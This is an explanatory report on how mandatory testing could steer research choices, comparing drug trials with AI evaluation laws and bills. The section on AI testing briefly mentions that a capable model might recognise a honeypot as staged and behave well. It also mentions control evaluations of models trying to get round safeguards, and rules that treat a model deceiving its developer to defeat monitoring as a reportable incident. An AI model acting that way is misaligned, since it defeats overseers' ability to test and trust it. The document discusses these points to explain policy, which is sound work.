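# How evaluation requirements could steer which AI capabilities developers choose to build

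## How a testing rule can change what gets built

An evaluation requirement is a legal or contractual duty to test a product for named properties before or after its release. Governments have long required such tests for drugs and medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act now requires them for general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risk. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), the Act leaves most of the technical content to industry.

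Required tests are meant to keep harmful or useless products away from the public. They can also affect what gets built, because developers usually know the requirements in advance and can consider them years earlier, when deciding what to work on. If a firm can complete the required tests for one kind of drug in two years but needs fifteen for another, it has a reason to drop the slower one before any regulator sees it. Economists have measured such effects in medicine, but it is much less certain whether required tests would influence AI developers in the same way.

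### How a developer chooses projects

A firm deciding whether to develop a product compares what it can expect to earn with what it will have to spend. In the simplest form:

expected return = chance of passing × yearly profit × years of profitable sale − cost of development and testing

A testing rule can change a product's chance of passing, its years of sale and its cost without changing the product itself. Suppose a drug firm has two candidates but only enough money to develop one. Each has a 20% chance of passing its trials and costs $200 million to develop and test. A patent protects each for 20 years from the day of invention, after which competitors copy it and the profit disappears. Drug A would earn $100 million a year and drug B $150 million. The table shows the expected return on each, first when both face a four-year trial and then when a rule worsens one of the three factors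 (chance of passing, years of sale or cost) for drug B alone.

| What the rule demands | Drug A | Drug B | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year trial for both drugs | $120m | $280m | B |
| Twelve-year trial for B | $120m | $40m | A |
| Testing that adds $200m to B's cost | $120m | $80m | A |
| Stricter proof that cuts B's chance to 12% | $120m | $88m | A |

Any one of the three changes reverses the ranking without changing the chemistry of either drug. On these numbers, drug B loses its lead if its trial lasts more than about nine years and four months. If the trial lasts more than about 13 years and four months, drug B would lose money, and no firm would develop it, however much capital the firm had.

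The example understates the disadvantage of slow projects because it counts a dollar earned in year 19 the same as a dollar earned in year 4. Real firms discount later income. At a discount rate of 8% a year, the twelve-year trial reduces the value of drug B's sales by about 65%, compared with half in the simple sum. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, include discounting in their model of drug development. They replace the years of sale with an "effective monopoly life", which is the number of years of patent-protected sale a firm can expect after allowing for the chance of failure, discounting, and the risk that a newer product takes over. The firm goes ahead only if that figure times the yearly profit covers the cost. They call the wait between invention and first sale the commercialization lag, and in medicine testing accounts for a large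 part of it.

A testing rule can change how much firms spend on research in total (its level) or which projects they fund (its direction). When the longer trial leads the firm to switch from drug B to drug A, it still spends $200 million, so only the direction changes. A richer firm that could afford both would still develop B for an expected gain of $40 million, which suggests that changes in how projects rank matter most when money, staff or equipment is scarce.

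Level and direction are hard to separate in practice, because even a uniform burden is most likely to stop the projects that were barely worth doing. A rule that added $150 million to the cost of every drug would leave B as far ahead of A as before, but it would turn A's expected gain of $120 million into a loss of $30 million, so the richer firm would now develop only B.

### Intended steering and distortion

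Some of this influence is intended. A ban on selling drugs that do not work should lead firms to stop developing drugs they expect not to work. Similarly, if a rule bars developers from releasing AI models that give real help with making a pathogen, and a developer responds by leaving that knowledge out of its next model, the rule has achieved its purpose.

Distortion is the difference between the projects firms choose under a rule and those they would choose if the regulator could observe the true outcome at no cost. The true, or final, outcome is whatever the test exists to protect or improve, such as survival in medicine or harm avoided in AI. A regulator who could observe it would still reject the useless drug and the dangerous model, so intended steering does not count as distortion. Distortion includes only the effects of the test being slow, expensive or inaccurate. In the example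 above, such a regulator would need no trial and the firm would pick drug B, so the move to drug A is distortion.

An inaccurate test can discourage useful work and leave dangerous work unchecked. Suppose the pathogen rule relies on virology questions that don't distinguish knowledge useful for weapons from knowledge useful for vaccines. A developer might then abandon a vaccine-design model that a better-informed regulator would have welcomed. And if the questions don't cover a dangerous skill, developers can keep building it without penalty.

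Budish and colleagues use a different basis for comparison. They compare the firm with a social planner who owns it, sells the product at cost and counts its value to everyone, but must still wait for the trial to finish. Other things being equal, this planner also prefers quick projects to slow ones, so a firm's reluctance to wait counts as distortion only where it exceeds the planner's. Their measure of distortion also includes failures unrelated to testing. They point out that no profit-seeking firm would pay for an expensive trial of whether a pattern of exercise prevents heart disease, because it could not charge people for using the answer. This would be true even if the regulator had perfect information.

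Nobody can observe the true outcome for free, so researchers have to estimate distortion indirectly. Finding some distortion doesn't settle whether a rule is bad. The time and money spent on trials produce knowledge that buyers and doctors would otherwise lack, and the distortion has to be weighed against that benefit.

### How a drug reaches the US market

In the United States, a firm cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. After laboratory and animal studies, the firm applies for permission to test the drug in people, and the agency has 30 days to respond. FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, describes the trial phases. Phase 1 tests the drug in 20 to 100 people over several months, mainly to find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and lasts several months to two years.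 Phase 3, which must show a benefit, enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years. By the agency's figures, about 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25–30% from Phase 3. A fourth phase monitors the drug after approval.

The law requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which means evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations. A control, often a group of patients on a placebo or an existing treatment, lets investigators separate the drug's effect from spontaneous recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation. FDA prefers to measure how patients feel, function or survive, according to its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), but it also accepts some surrogate endpoints, which are quicker measures that should predict such a benefit. The agency must also find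 that the benefits outweigh the risks, and a riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit.

The FDA recently changed how much proof it normally expects before approving a drug. Its public guide still tells developers to submit data from two large controlled trials, but since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence, such as animal studies or results from related drugs. In February 2026, two of the agency's leaders made this the normal expectation in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Draft guidance followed in June, with comments due by 22 September, according to *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on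 Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (Goodwin, 2026). For a firm choosing projects, a change like this alters the cost of testing a drug and possibly its chance of passing, even though the drug itself is the same.

The deadline comes from patents, which last 20 years in the US. Drug firms almost always hold the main patents before trials begin, because waiting would risk a rival filing first or a disclosure that spoiled their claim. Each year of testing therefore usually means one less year of protected sales, although the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 gives some of the time back to drugs that qualify. At the top of the ranges above, the three phases take a little over six years, but some trials take far longer. Budish and colleagues describe two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One took 3 years, and the other, in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, took 18.

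### How developers and outsiders test an AI model

AI models don't go through such a fixed sequence of phases. Testers run several kinds of evaluation to answer different questions, and may repeat the evaluations on each new version.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when asked or pushed, such as finding a flaw in software or planning a laboratory procedure. The result depends on how the testers push it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that exploited 5% of the software vulnerabilities in one benchmark. Another team gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, and it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that such a test sets a lower bound on what a model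 can do. Success proves that the model has the skill, but a model that has it may still fail if the testers do not try hard enough.

A model passes a test for dangerous capabilities when the testers find none, so a developer that pays for a more thorough test lowers its own chance of passing. Drug firms have the opposite incentive, because a drug passes when the trial shows an effect, and the firm has every reason to help the trial show one.

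A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when left to choose, such as whether it deceives a user to finish a task. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, distinguish this from capability, since a model may be able to deceive but seldom do it. Barnett and Thiergart think propensities are much harder to measure. One method is the honeypot, a staged situation in which the model could do harm and apparently escape notice. A honeypot can catch a badly behaved model, but good behaviour in one proves little, because a capable model might recognize that the situation is staged.

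Testers also examine the safeguards around a model, such as its training to refuse harmful requests or the software that monitors its activity. In red teaming, specialists attack these defences. Grey and Segerie distinguish this from control evaluations, which check whether safety measures still hold when the model tries to get round them. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-teaming exercises tend to stop once harmful content appears, and reports rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could have managed using an ordinary web search.

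Who does the testing also varies. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes evaluation by the developer's own staff, by contractors and by independent outsiders. Governments also run tests. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its work on both capabilities and safeguards in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites several cases, including an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that METR, a research organization specializing in such tests, carried out before the model's release. How much outsiders can learn depends on how much access the developer gives them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports broad academic agreement that deeper access allows closer scrutiny. It also reports a gap between the secure access arrangements that are technically possible and those in use.

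### Measured effects and inferred ones

The drug evidence is measured. The argument about AI is mostly inference from it.

Projects that a rule has discouraged are hard to identify because an abandoned project leaves no trace. Medicine has some unusual advantages for finding them, and Budish and colleagues used two of these to study cancer research. Doctors classify cancer by organ and stage, which amounts to a list of all the research that firms could have done, and patients' survival times can be used to predict fairly well how long a trial would have to last. The researchers could then compare that list with registered trials from 1973 to 2011 to find what was missing. AI has no comparable list of capabilities that developers might have built, and no public register of the projects they considered and dropped.

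AI has a long history of voluntary tests. Grey and Segerie argue that benchmarks, the standard test sets on which researchers compare models, shape the direction of research as well as record its progress. Computer vision researchers moved from handwritten digits in 1998 to small colour photographs, then to a collection of 1.2 million images in 2009, and each new set gave them their next target. This history is consistent with tests steering research, but it can't show how large the effect was, because nobody knows what researchers would have worked on otherwise, and no law required them to use those tests.

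*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI developers that divide their budgets each month between research, safety and product work, while benchmark scores influence customers, investors and a regulator. The benchmarks as a group give more weight to reasoning and coding than the simulated customers do, so a developer that follows the scores invests in a different mix of abilities from the one its customers need. That result is close to an assumption, because the researchers set the weights. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not as a prediction.

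The drug findings may also apply to AI more in some cases than in others. A long trial hurts a drug firm largely because it uses up patent time. A delay would more likely hurt an AI developer by letting a rival release a better model first, so a test that delayed every developer equally might do little harm.

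## What AI evaluation rules require developers to measure

How far a testing rule could redirect AI research depends on what developers have to measure and who chooses the test. China's testing standard for public chatbots deals largely with the content of their answers. Among the rules aimed at catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, only the European Union's directly require developers to test. California requires large developers to publish and follow their own testing plans, and New York will do much the same from 1 January 2027. As of December 2026, the stricter American rules, including any that would let the government stop a model, are still bills or proposals.

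### Laws already passed

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure computation. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities. Developers must evaluate these models with protocols and tools that reflect the "state of the art", attack them to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks they find. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them with fines from August 2026.

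Most of the detail is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must do so another way. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks from its model. The signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and must not release a model that exceeds that level. It must normally also use outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators.

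California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU figure, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and a summary of their assessments with each new frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to the California law, but it will give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

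### Bills and proposals

The most detailed federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925*, lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The provisions described here are from the July version.

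The bill has three tiers of duties, each adding to the one below. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would publish a report on each new model. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would also write and follow a risk framework and pay for an annual audit. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization. That organization would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate and report at least every six months.

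Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal take a different approach in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would set up a testing programme in the U.S. Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on request. In September 2026 the two senators pressed for a vote, but House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting past the November election (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senate negotiators had meanwhile drafted a separate bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Any bill that the current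 Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

The Massachusetts proposal is an amendment to an economic development bill. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would require large developers to publish a risk report every 180 days and have an outsider evaluate their models at least every 120 days. In early September, a conference committee had yet to decide whether to keep the provision, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information. Anthropic supported the provision, while Google and OpenAI objected. OpenAI wanted the state to copy an Illinois law from May, which requires annual outside audits but no outside review of the models themselves.

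Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal in June, the *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for it the same month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The essay compares advanced models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests and which regulators can ground. Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for placing evaluators inside the laboratories and giving government the power to block risky training. It also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

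The table sets out the laws, bills and proposals side by side. Anthropic's row describes the June framework.

| Rule and status | Trigger | Risks to assess | Who tests | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Developer, and usually an outside evaluator | Signatory must not release the model until the risk is acceptable; Commission can restrict or recall it |
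| California SB 53 (in force) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties also need revenue above $500m a year | CBRN weapons; cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting alone; evading control | Developer | Whatever the developer's own framework provides; fines for not following it |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Nearly the same as California | Nearly the same as California | Developer | Nearly the same as California |
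| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, with higher tiers set by revenue and AI spending | As California, plus help with cyber weapons | Developer; a licensed outside body also assesses the top tier | Recommended corrections; Commerce Department can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Hawley–Blumenthal (Senate bill) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Loss of control, scheming, weaponization, threats to infrastructure, harm to civil liberties, competition and jobs | Department of Energy | Report to the developer; no ban on release |
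| Massachusetts amendment (in conference in September) | "Large frontier developer", as the underlying bill defines it | Each type of catastrophic risk, plus automated AI research | Independent evaluator | Published report; no ban on release |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, and either AI revenue above $500m or AI research spending above $1bn a year | Biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control, automated research | Developer and independent evaluator | Options include fines, a ban on further releases and limits on models already in use |

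The triggers cover different firms. Suppose a developer earns $600 million a year from AI and has trained its best model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic's proposal would cover it, as would the EU's rules if it sold the model in Europe, but California's law and both federal bills would not. Suppose instead that a start-up has used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with $100 million of revenue and $1.5 billion of AI spending spread evenly over three years. The FRONTIER Act would treat it as a large developer, but Anthropic's proposal would exempt it because neither its revenue nor its spending is high enough in any one year.

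Computing power is also an imperfect guide to danger, and Anthropic expects that developers may come to need less of it to train a dangerous model. If so, a fixed trigger would miss a growing number of dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its triggers but not lower them. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, officials could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to enact it. Anthropic suggests that a trigger based on capabilities may eventually make sense. That would avoid the problem, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the testing rule applied to it.

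### Testing, publishing and reporting

California's law lets large developers decide most of what they must test. It lists no specific tests, but requires each large developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk and to follow that description. If a developer promises in its framework to run a biology test before each release, skipping the test breaks the law. If it promises something weaker, it only has to do that.

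The FRONTIER Act starts from the same arrangement. A large developer would have to explain in its framework how it identifies its own risk thresholds and checks each model against them, and how the results affect its decision to release the model or use it internally. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. The annual auditor would check compliance with the framework, so a developer with a modest framework could pass with modest tests. Developers in the bottom tier would publish the results of assessments "conducted pursuant to the frontier AI framework", but they would have no duty to write a framework, so a smaller developer might have nothing to report.

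Only very large developers would face an outside judgement on whether their precautions are good enough. The verification organization would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. The FDA makes a similar judgement about drugs, but it has controlled trials that measure a drug's benefit. A developer could in principle meet the verification organization's standard by making a model either more useful or safer.

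The Massachusetts amendment separates the two kinds of outside check more clearly. An auditor would confirm once a year that the developer had met its obligations. An evaluator would independently assess each catastrophic risk, with access to the developer's most capable models, and would review the developer's latest risk report and state any disagreement with it. Anthropic's framework gives its independent evaluators a similar role.

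Incident reporting begins only after something has gone wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report events such as the theft of model weights, a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to defeat its monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The bill excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke it, and Anthropic's framework has a similar exclusion. Without the exclusion, developers would have an incentive not to test for deception, because testing could produce incidents they would have to report.

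Few of the American proposals would hold up a model's release the way a clinical trial holds up a drug. The Massachusetts evaluations and the FRONTIER Act's outside assessments would follow a fixed schedule, whether or not a release was near. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill does ban release, but only for developers that refuse to take part in its evaluation programme or to supply the materials officials request. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that co-operated could release a model that had done badly. Officials would use the programme's findings to make recommendations to Congress on a permanent system, due within 360 days.

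The main exception is the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes orders by which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only with a new finding. A verification organization that concluded a model posed such a risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. Anthropic's framework lets lawmakers choose among several ways to block models. Under some of these, a regulator could act only on specified grounds, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and would have to go to court first.

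### The risks that recur and the ones that are missing

Nearly all of these rules cover cyberattacks, loss of control and help with biological weapons, but their wording affects what a test would have to show. California's law covers a cyberattack only when a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so it may not cover a model that makes a human hacker far more effective. The FRONTIER Act adds help with developing or releasing a cyber weapon, which would cover more of these cases.

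The FRONTIER Act also counts help with weapons as assistance only if it is "not publicly available", and excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. Testers would therefore need to compare what people can do with and without the model, for instance by giving one group the model and another an ordinary web search. Testing only whether the model can answer questions about a pathogen would not be enough. The comparison costs more than a set of questions because it needs human participants and time.

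Automated AI research, in which models speed up the development of better models, appears mainly in the newer texts. Anthropic includes it because it could make the other three risks grow faster. The Massachusetts evaluator would have to assess it along with any difficulty it creates for monitoring. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lists it among the findings that the Energy Department should report to Congress. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out automated research and lists the same dangers as California's, plus cyber weapons. A developer whose models were doing most of its research would therefore have to assess this ability only as a possible cause of a listed harm.

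The American state laws and the FRONTIER Act do not count everyday harms such as discrimination, privacy violations, fraud and lost jobs as catastrophic risks. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is an exception, since its list of adverse incidents includes "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. One model's effect on a labour market seems hard to measure in a laboratory test, and the bill leaves that problem to the Energy Department. Unlike the American texts, the EU Code also covers harmful manipulation.

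None of these rules requires a developer to show that its model works well, which is the main thing a drug trial tests. A model that gives poor legal advice could meet all of them. If required tests steer AI development, these would mostly discourage particular dangerous capabilities or encourage safeguards around them. They would do little to favour one useful capability over another, except where useful and dangerous capabilities overlap, as biology research and weapons knowledge do.

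### Who chooses the test

A rule can name a risk without specifying how to measure it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, reviews each provision of OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law. Khan finds that measurement methods and risk thresholds are among the proposal's least specified parts, while its plan to override state laws is far more detailed. The proposal never defines "severe risk", although its duties on evaluation and liability depend on the term. Loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up its own development) have no accepted measure, and Khan adds that even cyber and CBRN capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. OpenAI proposes that a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), develop the methods later with the companies.

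Khan was criticizing OpenAI's proposal, which differs from the laws and bills in the table. The proposal would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release, but CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. Still, several of the laws and bills have a similar gap. The FRONTIER Act counts "loss of control" as a reportable incident without defining it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines it so broadly that it includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Taken literally, that covers a chatbot that writes 200 words when asked for 100, so the Energy Department would have to decide which failures were worth measuring.

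Where a law does not specify the test, it usually refers to good practice. The EU uses the phrase "state of the art", while the FRONTIER Act requires developers to explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted" approaches, best practices and methods. These standards could lead to different tests, because a developer in Europe might have to replace a test once researchers produced a better one, while a test can remain widely accepted long after specialists have found its weaknesses. Under both standards, the developer makes the first choice of test, and much of the practice that sets the standard comes from developers.

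That choice can decide the result. A model's score on a cyber test depends heavily on the tools and attempts that testers allow it, as with GPT-4 Turbo, so requiring a test accomplishes little without a rule about how hard testers must try. The EU Code goes furthest, requiring signatories to try to draw out a model's abilities about as well as a realistic attacker could. Developers can also set different thresholds. One might treat a model as dangerous once it gives a novice any measurable help with a known pathogen, and another only once it can guide a novice through the whole process. Both could comply with California's law and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

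Under the FRONTIER Act, verification organizations would take over some of the developer's choice of what to measure. Each organization would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods when applying for a licence, and the Commerce Department would grant the licence only if it found them adequate. The department would have to revoke the licence if technical change made the methods obsolete. But the developer would still choose which organization to hire, and two licensed organizations might use quite different tests. Anthropic warns in its own framework that companies may look for the least demanding evaluator.

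## Trial length: why research moves to what can be proved quickly

Of the two prostate cancer trials that appeared in 2011, a private firm, Cougar Biotechnology, funded the 3-year trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute funded the 18-year one. The shorter trial tested a treatment for metastatic cancer, which has spread to other parts of the body. Only about 20% of patients with metastatic prostate cancer survive for five years. Investigators followed patients for a median of 12.8 months, long enough to show that the treatment added 3.9 months of life. The longer trial tested a treatment for localized cancer, which has not spread. About 80% of those patients survive for five years, so a difference in deaths takes much longer to appear, and investigators followed them for a median of 9.1 years.

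Budish and colleagues use the pair to introduce a wider claim that private firms put too little money into research that takes a long time to prove, even allowing for everyone's preference for earlier results. Testing this claim requires a way to distinguish that ordinary impatience from a distortion in investment, and their model provides one.

### How the model separates delay from distortion

The model compares a product's effective monopoly life (EML), the discounted years of protected sales that a firm can expect, with its effective total life (ETL), the discounted years for which it will be useful to anyone. Five quantities determine them:

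- t is the commercialization lag, in years from invention to first sale.
- T is the patent term, also counted from invention.
- p is the chance that the product succeeds in its trials.
- δ (delta) is society's discount factor, the weight of a benefit in one year relative to the same benefit a year earlier.
- η (eta) is the firm's extra impatience. It equals 1 for a firm as patient as society and is lower for a firm that wants its money sooner.

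The discount factor δ combines ordinary discounting with the yearly risk that a newer product replaces the current one. At δ = 0.95, a benefit ten years away counts for about 60% of the same benefit today. The firm uses ηδ where society uses δ.

The firm has protected sales from year t until the patent expires in year T, so its effective monopoly life adds up the weights of those years:

EML = p × [(ηδ)ᵗ + (ηδ)ᵗ⁺¹ + … + (ηδ)ᵀ⁻¹] = p × [(ηδ)ᵗ − (ηδ)ᵀ] / (1 − ηδ)

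Society benefits from year t onwards with no fixed end, because people can go on using the product after the patent expires:

ETL = p × [δᵗ + δᵗ⁺¹ + …] = p × δᵗ / (1 − δ)

Dividing the first by the second removes p and leaves the share of the product's useful life from which the firm profits:

EML / ETL = (1 − δ) / (1 − ηδ) × (ηᵗ − ηᵀδᵀ⁻ᵗ)

For a firm as patient as society, this simplifies to 1 − δᵀ⁻ᵗ. The table uses a 20-year patent and δ = 0.95. The two columns in years assume a patient firm and a product certain to succeed.

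| Lag before sale | Effective monopoly life | Effective total life | Ratio, patient firm (η = 1) | Ratio, impatient firm (η = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10.0 years | 17.1 years | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 9 years | 5.4 years | 12.6 years | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 15 years | 2.1 years | 9.3 years | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 20 years | 0 | 7.2 years | 0 | 0 |

Lengthening the lag from 3 years to 15 makes the product worth 46% less to society, because the benefits arrive later. The same change makes it worth 79% less to the patient firm, which also loses 12 of its 17 protected years.

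A long lag therefore creates a distortion only if the patent term starts at invention or the firm is less patient than society. Otherwise, the ratio does not fall as the lag grows. If patents never expired and firms were as patient as society, the ratio would be 1 at every lag, and a 15-year trial would reduce a project's value to the firm and to society by the same proportion. With patient firms, the ratio would also stay constant, though below 1, if each patent ran for a fixed number of years from first sale. When the patent term starts at invention and the firm is also impatient, each problem makes the other worse, because the early start removes years of protected sales and the firm gives too little weight to the years that remain.

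The falling ratio can lead a firm to choose the wrong projects as well as too few. Suppose two drugs each cost $1 billion to bring to market. One has a 3-year lag and would earn $150 million a year, and the other has a 15-year lag and would earn $400 million a year. If sold at cost, each would provide society with yearly benefits worth twice its yearly profit. By the table's figures for a patient firm, the quick drug returns about $1.5 billion and the slow one about $840 million, so the firm develops only the quick one. But the slow drug is worth more to society, at about $7.4 billion compared with about $5.1 billion for the quick one.

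Budish and colleagues give a more extreme example, a vaccine for 20-year-old men that would prevent prostate cancer. The disease mostly strikes men in their fifties or later, so a trial that waited for cases to appear would outlast the patent. A drug that extended dying patients' lives from six months to eight would do less good but would have most of its patent left after its trial. The vaccine's maker might also capture a smaller share of its product's value to society, as with the trial of exercise for heart disease.

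### Fewer trials where patients live longer

Budish and colleagues use the five-year survival rate to estimate how long a trial would take. They divide possible research into 201 groups, most of them a cancer of one organ at one stage, such as metastatic lung cancer. For each group, they use a National Cancer Institute registry to count the trials between 1973 and 2011 that its patients could join. The average group had 945 trials, with a range of 221 to 7,385.

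Raw counts show more trials for cancers with lower survival rates. Metastatic cancers, with a five-year survival rate of about 10%, had nearly 12,000 trials. Regional cancers, which have spread only to nearby tissue, had a survival rate of about 50% and roughly 10,400 trials. Localized cancers, at about 70%, had just over 6,000. Recurrent cancers, which return after treatment and usually have a poor outlook, had more than 17,000, while only about 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer. Adjusting for the years of life patients lose at each stage makes little difference.

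Across the 201 groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher is associated with 8.7% fewer trials. The figure rises to about 11% after adjusting for the number of patients, and to about 9% after adjusting for the years of life lost. The relationship also holds between stages of the same cancer and between different cancers at the same stage. Excluding metastatic cancers changes it little, so it does not simply reflect a concentration of research on dying patients.

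These are counts of trials, so a study of 30 patients counts as much as one of 3,000. They are a reasonable guide to how often someone thought a group of patients was worth studying, but not to how much money each group received.

### Private and public trials compared

Factors other than trial length could explain the pattern. Scientists may have fewer promising ideas for treating early cancers. Patients who expect to die soon may be willing to pay more for a treatment, which would make late-stage drugs more profitable. Research on early cancers may also cost more for reasons unrelated to time. Even if longer trials do cause the decline, that alone would not establish a distortion.

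The paper addresses this last possibility by comparing publicly and privately funded trials. An increase of ten percentage points in five-year survival is associated with 8.6% fewer public trials. For private trials the decline is 4.4 points greater, or about 13% in total. The paper describes the private relationship as about 35% larger, but that figure comes from dividing 4.4 by the private total of 13. Relative to the public decline, the private decline is about 50% larger.

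A cause that affected both kinds of funder equally, such as a lack of good ideas or a dislike of waiting, would make public and private trials fall at the same rate. The comparison therefore rules out such a cause as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out causes that affect firms more. For example, if patients with deadlier cancers will pay more, that would influence a profit-seeking firm more than a government institute, and could produce a gap even if every trial took the same time. The comparison also cannot show how much of the shared 8.6% comes from the length of trials and how much from science. To separate the two, Budish and colleagues look at blood cancers, where regulators accept a quicker measure than survival and the decline disappears.

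The size of the gap is also uncertain, because public trials are an imperfect model of what society would choose. If government agencies deliberately fund the long trials that firms neglect, the comparison overstates how far firms depart from the ideal. But many public trials test new uses for drugs that firms have already developed, which makes public research more like private research and would lead the comparison to understate the gap.

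A larger weakness is that the registry lists no sponsor for about half the trials. About three-quarters of the rest are public, but the authors suspect that private trials more often lack a label. If labels were missing equally often for early and late cancers, the overall private share would be distorted but the comparison would not be affected. If firms were less likely to report sponsoring trials in patients who live longer, part of the gap would come from record-keeping. The authors do not expect this, but they cannot check for it.

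The longest trials fit the patent explanation well. About 120 trials with a known sponsor ran for more than 20 years, long enough for a patent taken out at the start to expire. Only six of these were private, and their recorded lengths of more than 60 years are probably typing errors. The longest other private trial lasted 18.7 years.

The history of prevention drugs is similar. Budish and colleagues examined all six drugs on a published list of FDA-approved prevention drugs and found that no firm had brought any of them to market by paying for a long trial itself. Two, including tamoxifen for preventing breast cancer, won approval through publicly funded trials, and the other four relied on measures that gave results sooner.

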